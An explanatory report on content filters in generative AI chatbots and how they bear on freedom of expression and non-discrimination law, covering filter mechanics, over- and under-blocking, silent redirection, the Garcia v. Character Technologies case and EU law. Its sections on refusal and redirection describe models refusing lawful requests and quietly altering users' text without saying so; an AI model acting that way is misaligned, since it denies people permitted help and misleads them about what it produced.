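# Freedom of expression and non-discrimination in the content filters of generative AI products

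## How content filters in AI products work and which rights they touch

Generative AI products, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text, images, sound or video in response to what a user types or uploads. Their providers, the companies that build the models or run the products, restrict material that the law forbids and legal material that they consider dangerous or offensive. An output filter is any mechanism that stops or changes what the product would otherwise produce, whether the provider trains it into the model or runs it as a separate check.

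Content filters affect freedom of expression because people use generative AI products both to find information and to express themselves. A filter can interfere with a question about a medicine or a request for help with a letter to a newspaper. Filters also affect equality, since they may stop one group's requests more often than another's. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression*, a draft sent to member states in March 2026, warns that badly designed filters risk becoming undue influence, manipulation or, at worst, censorship. It adds that neglected moderation can help discrimination and hate speech spread, so a provider cannot avoid the problem by filtering less.

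### Where a request can stop

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* opens with the example of a user who asks ChatGPT how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives, and the question alone is not enough to tell which.

The earliest filter applies to the text a language model learns from, because its developer can leave documents out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for models whose weights anyone can download. It compared versions of a model trained on unfiltered, weakly filtered and strongly filtered text, using tests of general knowledge and WMDP-Bio, a set of questions that stands in for dangerous biological knowledge. Filtering in several stages generally did less damage to general knowledge than filtering in one, but it was slightly worse at keeping the dangerous knowledge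 out. If a developer had filtered out pyrotechnics in the same way, the firework user would see a vague or mistaken answer and could not tell from the screen whether it came from filtering or ordinary ignorance.

Providers can also train the model itself to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones and refuse the latter. OpenAI found this yes-or-no approach poorly suited to "dual-use" questions, whose answers can serve good or bad purposes. With GPT-5 it switched to "safe-completions", a training method that focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of guessing what the user intends. It reported that GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, especially on dual-use questions. The firework user would get either a full answer or a refusal under the older method, but may get the general principles without the risky detail under the newer one. In both cases the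 user sees an ordinary chat message in the model's usual tone and has to trust any reason it gives.

The third place is the system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Providers write some of these instructions, and the companies and institutions that build services on their models write others. A school, for example, could tell its homework assistant to avoid the subject of explosives altogether. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instruction applies when those of OpenAI, the developer and the user conflict. Providers can also add hidden instructions during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when the company's software detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, it can automatically add instructions to the system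 prompt to steer the reply. The user then sees a more guarded answer than the model would otherwise have given, and Anthropic does not mention telling the user about the added instructions.

Many products also check the prompt separately before the model answers. In the version that Google's *Safety settings* describes for developers, a blocked prompt makes the whole request fail and returns an error message with instructions to modify the input and retry. Microsoft's error message includes the category that triggered the block, such as violence or self-harm, according to its *Default safety policies*. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers its cloud service, lists a code for prohibited content but also codes for "other" and for an unspecified reason. These messages go to the business customer's software, so what the user sees depends on what the customer built. One service may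 show the category, while another may report only that something went wrong.

A similar check runs on the model's answer. The firework question could pass the prompt check, but the answer could still fail if it described how to make an igniting charge. Google's filter then stops the text and clears the reply, and the model receives no feedback. A user watching the words appear one by one may see the answer break off halfway.

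The last place a filter can act is the account. Anthropic looks for patterns of violations and can warn a user, close the account or switch off a particular tool. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. So a question about fireworks that is innocent on its own could count against someone who asked about detonators last week. Account settings can also loosen a filter. Anthropic gives some users models without certain output checks, after staff have examined whether the user's organisation is legitimate, complies with company policy and keeps information secure. OpenAI likewise reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for "trusted defenders". An ordinary user may see a warning or a locked account, but otherwise sees no sign of these controls, because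 nobody shows them the answer a vetted account would have received.

For rights, the most important feature of these filters is probably that some are easier to notice than others. A prompt that fails a check produces an error that someone can log and dispute, whereas missing training data and hidden instructions leave the user with an answer that looks complete.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

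The separate checks on prompts and answers rely on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. A classifier gives each text a score for each type of harm, and the filter blocks text that scores above a threshold. Google's cloud filter produces two scores between 0 and 1, one for how likely the text is to be harmful and one for how severe the harm would be, and sorts each into negligible, low, medium or high. The customer then picks a setting, such as "Block few", which blocks only text that scores high, or "Block most", which blocks everything that scores low or above.

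Google's sample code sets every filter to its strictest level and asks the model for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, with the instruction to be as mean as possible. In the sample result, the filter rates the probability of harassment as medium and blocks the answer. Google defines harassment as abusive comments aimed at another individual, so insults aimed at the universe don't fit the definition. This is an example of over-blocking, which means stopping content that is lawful and that the provider's own rules permit. A filter's false-block rate is the share of permitted content that it wrongly stops.

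With the filter on "Block few", the insult to the universe would have gone through, but so would any real harassment that scored medium. Letting through content that the filter was meant to stop is called under-blocking. As long as some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold eliminates both errors. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only a better classifier reduces both. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Wisniak (2025) describes the same trade-off in the use of language models to moderate online platforms, and argues that thresholds chosen without input from diverse communities may be hard to justify.

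Over-blocking and under-blocking can both silence people, so under-blocking is a problem for expression as well as safety. Wisniak notes that people who face unchecked abuse, particularly women and members of marginalised groups, often censor themselves or leave the platform. Over-blocking has its own chilling effect, since people who expect a sanction stop raising sensitive subjects. Over-blocking affects the person who asked for the text, while under-blocking often harms someone who never used the product.

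Anthropic runs several classifiers at once. Each added classifier can catch more harmful requests, but it can also block more harmless ones. Even if each filter's error rate is tolerable, together they can block enough harmless requests to irritate users.

Filters also differ in what their scores measure. The filter in Google's developer documentation blocks content based only on the probability that it is unsafe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score as more probably unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might find the second sentence more severe. Microsoft's *Content filters* describes a system that grades severity instead, and by default blocks prompts and answers at medium severity or above. A customer who chose "medium" from both companies would therefore get filters that block content on different grounds.

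The companies also set different defaults. Google leaves its adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers those models safe enough for most uses without them. The trade-off remains, since a model that has learned to refuse also refuses too much or too little. But this behavior has no setting that a customer can adjust or an outsider can inspect.

### Refusal and redirection

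A refusal is an open failure to produce what the user asked for. It can be partial. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wanted its models to behave, a user asks for a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn, someone fun and active, "no white people". The approved reply offers to write the ad, explains that it cannot include a racial exclusion because that would be discriminatory, and supplies a draft without one. The user knows exactly what is missing and why. (A companion example has the user exclude parents instead, and there the approved reply simply writes the ad.)

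Redirection means producing something other than what the user asked for without saying so. If the model had handed over the same cleaned-up ad without comment, the user would have had to spot the change. That is easy with a roommate ad, but much harder with a long essay that argues the opposite of what the user wanted or a translation into a language the user cannot read. The user might then publish, under their own name, an opinion they do not hold.

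Redirection is more troubling than refusal for freedom of expression, even where it blocks less, because a user who does not notice it cannot respond as a refused user can, by rephrasing, complaining or going to another product. Safe-completions can fall into either category. An answer that leaves out dangerous detail is a partial refusal if it discloses the omission and a redirection if it appears complete. Most of the 2025 examples disclose what they withhold. OpenAI has since rewritten the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization.

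### Unlawful content and lawful but harmful content

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case of unlawful content. Google blocks it with a filter that customers cannot adjust, and Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of known material. Hardly anyone thinks providers need an elaborate justification for these measures.

Lawful but harmful content is legal content that a provider or regulator thinks may do damage. One of OpenAI's 2025 examples is a request for a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbour called John, to turn him against the current mayor. Sending a neighbour even a nasty letter about the mayor is legal in any democracy. The approved reply declines to exploit John's insecurities and offers a persuasive letter aimed at nobody in particular. OpenAI said it was being cautious because its models were becoming more persuasive. The same rules allowed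 the model to write a speech for a named candidate, and treated it as a mistake to flatly refuse a user who asked the model to challenge his voting intentions.

The John example is hard because political speech is central to freedom of expression. A provider that blocks John's letter needs better reasons than one that blocks unlawful content, because it can cite only its own policy and its own estimate of the harm, not a statute. An observer also cannot tell from the technical settings whether the blocked content is unlawful. Google's fixed filters also cover some personal information, which is often lawful to write down, and its adjustable "hate speech" category may catch both crimes and mere rudeness, depending on the country.

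### The rights texts

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas across borders and through any medium. As Wisniak explains, it permits restrictions only if they are set out in law and necessary for a purpose the article lists, such as protecting other people's rights or public order.

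Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. The Council of Europe stresses that this includes ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", which a cautious filter is likely to score as harmful. Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, so someone can rely on it together with Article 10 if a restriction on speech affects one group more than others.

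In the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, Article 11 protects freedom of expression and information, and Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, race, language, religion, political opinion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Article 52(1) sets conditions for limiting any Charter right, including a basis in law and proportionality. Proportionality means roughly that a limit must serve its aim, go no further than needed and do more good than harm.

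The First Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits the government from abridging freedom of speech. It does not list permitted restrictions, and American courts have worked out the exceptions case by case.

Most of these texts primarily bind states. The First Amendment restrains government, the two treaties bind the countries that joined them, and the Charter addresses EU institutions and member states that are applying EU law. They therefore apply differently to a private company that declines to write a letter to John than to a ministry that bans it. But the Council of Europe notes that states must sometimes protect expression even in relations between private parties, and under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights. The European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on a case about generative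 AI when the Council's experts wrote in March 2026.

This raises three questions. When is it justified to filter lawful content, given that every threshold blocks some harmless requests? May a filter treat the same request differently depending on the user's age, profession or country, as providers already do for vetted accounts? How should a provider record its filtering choices and the reasons for them, so that a regulator or a user whose request was blocked can check those reasons?

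## Whether an AI system's output is protected expression

A filter interferes with freedom of expression only if it affects somebody's expression. Unlike a banned book, a chatbot's answer has no obvious author, so anyone who objects to a filter on this ground first has to explain whose freedom it limits.

The chatbot itself is unlikely to have a right to free expression. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) sets out a popular philosophical view that language models are not conscious and have no interests of their own for a right to protect. Some philosophers think the question of consciousness is still open, but the main legal arguments don't depend on it. They concern the user who speaks through the tool, the user who reads the answer, and the provider that decides how the model behaves.

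Lawyers also distinguish between coverage and protection. Expression is covered if the state needs a justification for restricting it, and protected if the state lacks a sufficient one. In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) stresses that states could still prohibit defamatory output or ban chatbots from school exams if AI output were covered. The dispute is therefore about whether a state must justify restricting AI output at all.

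### Whose expression a filter could limit

People have always expressed themselves with tools and with other people's help. A user who asks a chatbot for a letter to a newspaper, reads the draft and sends it under their own name has adopted its words. On this argument, a filter that blocks the draft interferes with the user's own speech.

The main objection to treating AI output as the user's expression is that the user doesn't control the words. Brown discusses a paper by Fisher, another philosopher, who argues that users cannot be the sole authors of AI output because the model makes so many of the detailed decisions. But Fisher accepts that users can make the text their own by pasting it into a post. Brown suspects that this concession undermines the objection, since posting a deepfake would seem to count as adopting it too. Filters raise a further difficulty because they act before there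 is any text to adopt. The user has only made a request, and can still write the text without AI.

An argument based on the user's rights as a reader avoids the problem of authorship, because freedom of expression includes a right to receive information whether or not the source has rights. Brown cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The US government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist invited to a university colloquium, and the Supreme Court acknowledged that the refusal limited the First Amendment rights of the people who wanted to hear him. The government still won, which shows that the First Amendment can cover an interest without protecting it in a particular case. If a chatbot's answer is also information that people want to receive, a state needs a justification for blocking it.

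But Mandel was a person with something to say. Critics doubt that text without a human intention behind it is speech, and if it isn't, a right to receive speech doesn't cover it. Bassini answers with a comparison from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: for the reader, a government that censors an algorithm's political novel is as troubling as one that censors Tolstoy's. This seems right when the government objects to the ideas in the novel. The right to information may not always favour leaving chatbots unregulated, however. Brown points out that it could also support laws that require chatbots to answer questions on controversial topics or present contrasting views.

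Providers can argue that choosing what to publish is itself expression. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not force newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that platforms "are making expressive choices" when they use their guidelines to decide which posts to display and in what order. The Court did not finally decide whether either law was constitutional. A company that trains its model to write some things and refuse others arguably makes similar choices, so a law that dictates them would interfere with its expression.

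A company only has to show that the rules it sets for its model are expressive, not that it endorses every answer, so the objection that the model often says things its developers disagree with is weaker than it seems. Brown's objection is stronger. Under *Spence v. Washington* (1974), conduct counts as expression only if someone intends it to convey a message that an audience would recognise. A refusal to write racist jokes may pass that test, but a filter that blocks spam or stops a conversation becoming too sexual may not convey a message to anyone.

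### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first US case to explore these arguments about generative AI concerned too little filtering. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2024. He had allegedly become addicted to a chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, a service on which users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The companies asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit*).

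On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. At that stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and the heading of that part of her order added "at this stage". According to the passage that Courthouse News quotes, the companies had missed the real question because they compared the chatbot with other media that the First Amendment protects without explaining how it resembled them.

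Conway also held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) explains that the company needed to rely on the rights of its millions of users because Conway had written that a chatbot is not a "person" and that the Bill of Rights therefore does not protect it. The order did not decide whether the chatbot's output is speech.

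In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman (2025) is baffled by the doubt about whether a chatbot's output is speech. He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only sensible question is who the speaker is. He thinks the defendant companies avoided that question for a tactical reason. By focusing on listeners, they did not have to say that they publish what the chatbot writes, which could hurt them in a later defamation case, but they also gave up some of their best First Amendment arguments.

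FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, wanted an appeals court to step in quickly because early rulings on a new medium can remain the default for decades. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that Conway assumed from the start that the output was not expressive and failed to consider everyone whose rights were involved, including the developers who design the model and the users who write the prompts.

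TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, made the best case for the ruling in a brief it filed in the case. It argued that the model produces text by statistical methods without human intent to express anything, that copyright law already denies protection to works without a human author, and that a court needs evidence before it can decide the First Amendment question. The copyright comparison is weak because, as Bassini notes, copyright has always been built around a human author, while protected speech can exist without a human speaker.

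The argument about evidence is much stronger. Setzer's chatbot was customised, and before deciding whose expression it was, a court might reasonably want to know how much of its character came from the company, how much from a user and how much from neither. Conway's order is easier to defend as a decision to postpone the question than as an explanation of what counts as speech.

Garcia's lawyers also cited a case in which the owners of a talking cat named Blackie had tried to claim free speech on his behalf. The court replied that he "can clearly speak for himself". Garcia argued that the companies were likewise attributing speech to something that is not a person, and the companies called the precedent "misplaced", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The case is a good argument against the idea that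 chatbots have rights, but not against the users' claim to a right of their own.

Conway declined to hold that the outputs are protected speech, but she did not rule that they are unprotected. Supporters of the lawsuit have overstated the order, including the Tech Justice Law Project, which describes it as establishing that the outputs are not protected speech.

She also allowed the product liability claims to go ahead as far as they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Goldman thinks nobody can draw that line. Content filters lend his view some support, because a filter is a technical part of the app whose only purpose is to control which words appear.

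The court made no final ruling on the speech question. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, and Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they also settled four other cases. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's refusal to decide the question early, and it does not bind other courts.

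Later decisions have touched on the question without resolving it. In *NetChoice v. Carr*, a 2025 case about a Georgia social media law, a federal court repeated that the First Amendment protects a "right to receive information and ideas". That supports the first step of the reader's argument, but the information in that case came from people. In another case, a court refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder and suicide. *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, from The Answer San Diego, describes a dispute about a related case in a state court, not about whether ChatGPT's output is speech.

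### The European argument from the right to receive

Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, thinks the search for a speaker is a mistake. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives freedom of expression to "everyone", which the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted to include companies, especially in the media. Extending it to an AI system would be awkward, since only a victim of a violation can bring a case. A court could treat the programmers as the speakers, but these systems infer their answers from data, and those answers can differ from anything the programmers put in.

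The case law on Article 10's freedom to receive information is more helpful. In *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), a Turkish court blocked all of YouTube to stop access to ten pages. Some law professors complained. The European Court accepted them as victims, even though the order was not aimed at them, and found that the block violated Article 10. In other cases the Court has extended the right to receive information beyond public affairs to culture and pure entertainment. Bassini concludes that any measure limiting what generative AI can produce could come before the Court under the ordinary Article 10 test, whoever the speaker is.

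This is a good argument about state censorship, and it doesn't require a theory of machine authorship. However, *Cengiz* only partly supports it. People made the videos on YouTube, and the professors complained about losing the ability to share information as well as to receive it. The Court would have to extend its reasoning to cover newly generated text. Bassini also deliberately leaves out the user's role in writing prompts because, he argues, users have less power to shape the public sphere. That is a serious gap for content filters, since many blocked requests come from people who want help saying something.

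The Council of Europe's guidance note on generative AI is more useful on that point. Paragraph 40 concedes that it is "still debated" whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression, and then suggests four things to consider:

1. whether a person directs the expression, or a system produces it partly or fully automatically, for instance through an AI agent;
2. which design choices the developers made at each stage, why they made them, and how those choices affect freedom of expression;
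3. the substance of what the human expression conveys, given that the output draws on the user's prompt and on earlier expression by other people;
4. how the output relates to the human input, and whether it reflects, transforms or departs from what the user intended.

The Council of Europe does not say how much weight each criterion carries or how many an output must satisfy, so the criteria give a judge or regulator points to consider, not a pass-or-fail test.

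The guidance note also has modest legal status. A committee of experts known as MSI-AI drafted it, and the Council of Europe's *Public consultation on the draft guidance note* describes it as non-binding guidance for member states. The organisation's steering committee on media and information society adopted it at its 3–5 December 2025 meeting. It then went to the Ministers' Deputies, who represent the member governments. The Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 8 April 2026* (2026) records that they adopted several other texts that day, including a recommendation on online safety, but only "took note" of this one. A lawyer can cite the note as an official committee's considered view, but not as a rule that governments have agreed to follow.

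### A flyer, a question and an agent

Suppose a tenant dictates a flyer to a chatbot, announcing a protest outside the town hall at noon on Saturday and saying that the mayor lied about the rent freeze. The tenant chose the message and will hand out the flyer, so this is about as close to ordinary human speech as AI output gets. Even Fisher's objection about control has little force here, because the tenant has already decided almost everything the flyer will say. The right to receive information fits this case less well, since the tenant already knows what the flyer should say, though passers-by have an interest in reading it.

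If a filter quietly changes "lied" to "was mistaken", the flyer departs from what the tenant intended. A careless reading of the fourth criterion would then make the flyer less deserving of protection because of the filter's own interference. A court should compare the altered flyer with what the tenant asked for, not judge it as if the tenant had wanted the change.

Suppose a state has ordered chatbots not to say which government ministers have criminal convictions, and a user asks. An argument based on the user's own speech is weak here, because the user isn't trying to communicate anything to others and, as Brown observes, people remain free to ask whatever they like even if a chatbot is programmed not to answer. The Council of Europe's criteria hardly apply either, since they are about assisted expression. The right to receive information, however, applies directly. If the chatbot wrongly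 named an innocent minister, the state could still have a good reason to act against that answer, but this would not obviously justify banning the whole subject.

An agent that posts on its own is the hardest case. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to "get involved in local politics", and overnight it posts two hundred comments about a planning dispute. The user chose neither the topic nor the opinions and has adopted none of the comments. The first and fourth criteria count against treating the comments as the user's speech. If the user had specified the argument and approved a sample, the answer might well be different.

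Bassini's theory would still cover the two hundred comments, because residents might want to read them. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, reaches a similar result under American law, arguing that humans design the systems, prompt them and read what they produce. For Mei, AI output would fall outside the First Amendment only if a system became so independent that no human was involved in producing it. Such broad coverage is uncomfortable because it gives a flood of automated comments the same initial protection as the tenant's flyer. But coverage only requires the state to justify its restriction. A limit on automated posting that applies regardless of the opinion expressed should be much easier to justify than a ban on comments criticising the mayor.

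### A right for the provider that does not help the user

The provider's editorial argument differs from the other two because it protects the filter rather than the person whose request the filter blocks. California has passed a law requiring chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to take steps to limit sexually explicit content shown to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. A provider could object that such a law takes over its editorial decisions. Mei argues that once courts treat moderation as editorial judgment, laws that compel or prohibit it are presumptively unconstitutional. Mei regrets this result and fears that the First Amendment is becoming a general veto on regulation.

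The argument could fail because the filter might not convey a message under *Spence*, or because the state might have a strong enough reason for a narrow rule about children. The challenger also needs standing, the legal right to bring the case. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, held in July that one group of challengers had no standing to contest a Texas requirement that digital services monitor and filter content. The editorial argument has less history in Europe. Bassini explains that EU law long treated online services as neutral intermediaries, which left little room to argue that they were speaking.

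Where the argument succeeds, it protects the provider's freedom to filter less or more than the state wants. If the chatbot refuses to write the tenant's flyer, the tenant cannot sue the provider under the First Amendment, because the provider is a private company. If the state then passed a law requiring chatbots to write political flyers for everyone, the provider could cite *Tornillo* and argue that the state cannot force it to write a flyer, just as it cannot force a newspaper to print a candidate's reply.

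The company in *Garcia* could assert its users' constitutional right to receive speech in its own defense, but those users could not have asserted that right against the company if it had refused to answer them. To challenge a private filter, a user needs a legal duty that binds the company, and in the United States the company's own free-speech rights may limit what that duty can require.

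## Who must respect these rights when a private company runs the filter

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a tenant's flyer accusing the mayor of lying about the rent freeze. Parliament may have banned chatbots from accusing officials of lying. Or it may have made providers pay damages for defamatory answers, and this provider decided that flyers about mayors weren't worth the risk. Or no law may be involved, and the company doesn't want its product writing political flyers. The tenant has very different legal claims in each case, although the refusal probably looks the same.

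### Orders and pressure from the state

A state that bans the flyer interferes with expression directly. Both the tenant and the provider can rely on Article 10 of the European Convention against a European state, or on the First Amendment against an American one. After *Cengiz*, it shouldn't matter to the European Court of Human Rights that the ban names only providers. The tenant has little argument against the company, which was obeying the law.

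Liability rules are harder to challenge because the state may never mention a filter. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an EU directive that made large sharing platforms liable for their users' copyright infringements unless they made their best efforts to keep infringing uploads off their services. The Court accepted that platforms with huge numbers of uploads could comply only by using automatic filters. It therefore treated the directive itself as a limit on users' freedom of expression, but upheld it because of its safeguards for lawful uploads. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot provider could realistically avoid liability only by blocking every flyer about a mayor, the state would have to justify the liability rule.

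American courts look at whether the government coerced the private company. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a gun-rights organisation pursue its claim that a New York official had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. But in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a few weeks later, social media users lost their case against federal officials because they could not tie the removal of their posts closely enough to official pressure. The platforms might have removed the posts anyway under their own policies. A chatbot user would probably find such a link even harder to prove, since a refusal that comes from training leaves no record of anyone deciding to block that request.

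Governments can also press providers to filter less or to change what their models write. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the visibility condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

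The rule against hidden judgments could help freedom of expression, because it would cover some forms of redirection. But the order's version of neutrality is odd, because the only ideology it singles out is "diversity, equity and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

The government has considerable freedom as a customer, and the order itself says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market. But providers may not want to maintain separate models for the government and everyone else, so a condition in a federal contract could change what the public sees. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make American organisations adopt a policy opposing prostitution in exchange for money to fight AIDS, because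 the condition reached beyond the funded work. A provider could make a similar argument about a contract that dictated how its public chatbot answers. A member of the public who merely noticed that the chatbot had become more reluctant to discuss systemic racism would have a much weaker claim, because the provider may have made that change voluntarily.

### Filters that a company chooses

If the provider decides by itself that its chatbot won't write political flyers, no state has interfered. Quintais, Appelman and Ó Fathaigh explain in *Using Terms and Conditions to apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* that the law starts by treating the company and the user as equal parties to a contract. The company sets its terms, and a user who dislikes them can negotiate or go elsewhere. They argue that this assumption doesn't fit large social media platforms, whose users have to accept the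 terms. It doesn't fit the big chatbots either, since nobody negotiates with OpenAI over what ChatGPT will write, although an unhappy user can switch to a competitor more easily than someone whose friends are all on one social network.

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should avoid harming human rights and address the harm it is involved in, even where the local government does nothing. The steps Quintais and colleagues list include adopting a clear policy, looking for actual and potential harm, acting on the findings, checking whether the measures work, reporting on them and helping to provide a remedy. A provider that followed the Principles would test its rule on political flyers before adopting it, and would have to reconsider if the rule also stopped people from announcing tenants'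 meetings.

The Guiding Principles are not legally binding, so the tenant cannot sue a company for ignoring them. They matter mainly because investors, campaigners and lawmakers use them as a standard.

The European Convention can also help the tenant indirectly, because Article 10 gives states a duty, called a "positive obligation", to protect expression between private parties. In *Remuszko v. Poland*, which Quintais and colleagues discuss, a media outlet had refused to publish a man's paid advertisement. Poland argued that the Convention did not govern disputes between private parties. The European Court disagreed and reviewed the case, but the man still lost because the Polish courts had carefully weighed his interests against the publishers' rights. The Court generally needs strong reasons to replace a national court's judgment with its own.

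The tenant would therefore have to sue in the national courts and then complain to the European Court that the state had failed to protect their rights. The complaint would probably fail. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), campaigners could not collect signatures in a privately owned shopping centre, and the Court found no violation because they had other ways to reach people. The Court said it might decide differently if a private owner's ban prevented "any effective exercise" of freedom of expression. A filter does not have that effect on a tenant who can use a word processor. A person with a severe disability who can write only with an AI tool would have a better case if the tool refused all political subjects.

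### "Due regard" for fundamental rights

EU law goes further for some services. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, governs online intermediaries, which transmit, store or help people find information that comes from others. Article 14(4) requires them to be "diligent, objective and proportionate" when they apply and enforce the restrictions in their terms and conditions. They must also have "due regard" to the rights and interests of everyone involved, including users' freedom of expression. The rule protects lawful content that only a company's own terms prohibit, and it binds intermediaries of every size. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties itself, extends the requirement to the design of the restrictions and refers to the UN Guiding Principles.

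Lawyers disagree about how far this gives fundamental rights effect between private parties. A right has direct effect if a user can sue a company for violating it, and indirect effect if a court uses it only to interpret another rule, such as a contract clause. Quintais and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) makes indirect effect possible, and that a platform must therefore consider users' rights in individual decisions as well as in general risk assessments.

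Earlier rulings by national courts differed. In the Netherlands, public figures brought at least six cases after Facebook, LinkedIn or YouTube removed their posts or videos under rules on Covid-19 disinformation, and lost all of them. The Dutch judges accepted that these platforms matter for public debate, but followed *Appleby* in saying they would intervene only if a platform's rules had destroyed the essence of the right to freedom of expression. Germany's Federal Court of Justice demanded more of Facebook in July 2021. It ordered the company to restore posts it had deleted as hate speech, and held that it must tell users in advance that it intends to block their account, give a reason and allow a reply.

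Wischmeyer, a German law professor, considered in a legal opinion whether the German standards still apply under the DSA, in particular the requirement that a platform have an "objective reason" for a restriction. He concluded that EU fundamental rights have an indirect effect largely comparable to that of German constitutional rights. If he is right, a German court could ask the chatbot company why it prohibits political flyers, whereas a court that followed the Dutch cases would have little need to ask.

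Mast and Ollig (2023) explore objections to this way of making law in *The Lazy Legislature*. Legislators normally translate broad rights into specific duties, but here they have mostly told companies to consider the Charter of Fundamental Rights and work out the balance themselves. They suggest that one could call such a legislature lazy. Another objection is constitutional, since Article 51(1) of the Charter addresses EU institutions and member states but doesn't mention private companies, and an ordinary regulation cannot amend the Charter. Mast and Ollig note the possible answer that Article 51(1) only divides responsibility between EU and national law and leaves open whether the Charter can bind private parties.

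When Mast and Ollig wrote, the EU's Court of Justice had given no general ruling on the question. It had let people rely on the Charter's ban on discrimination directly against private parties, but only to make up for a member state's failure to implement a directive properly. So a user who complains that a filter discriminates has somewhat more case law to cite than the tenant, who complains only about expression.

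Article 14(4) seems better read as giving fundamental rights indirect effect, because its reference to those rights would otherwise add very little. But Quintais and colleagues concede that the DSA's procedures do not create a new right to sue. Users can complain to the company or a regulator, but the regulator has wide discretion over whether to pursue a complaint.

Article 14 is also hard to apply to chatbots because it concerns restrictions on information that users provide, and a chatbot user provides the prompt. Read literally, the rule might apply if a filter blocked the tenant's prompt but not if a second filter blocked the finished flyer, although the tenant ends up without a flyer either way. The rule also assumes that a company writes terms and then applies them. Joan Barata, a legal scholar, told Tech Policy Press that an AI chat is more complex than a traditional platform because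 providers implement some content policies at the technical level without formulating them as rules. A model may refuse political flyers because of its training even though the terms don't prohibit them. It would be strange if a company could avoid Article 14(4) by training a restriction into a model without writing it down, and the recital about design is a good argument against allowing that.

### The designation of ChatGPT

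On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest tier by designating it a "very large online search engine". The announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. These include assessing and reducing risks from illegal content and risks to minors, users' wellbeing, elections, public security and fundamental rights. OpenAI could be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue, according to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*.

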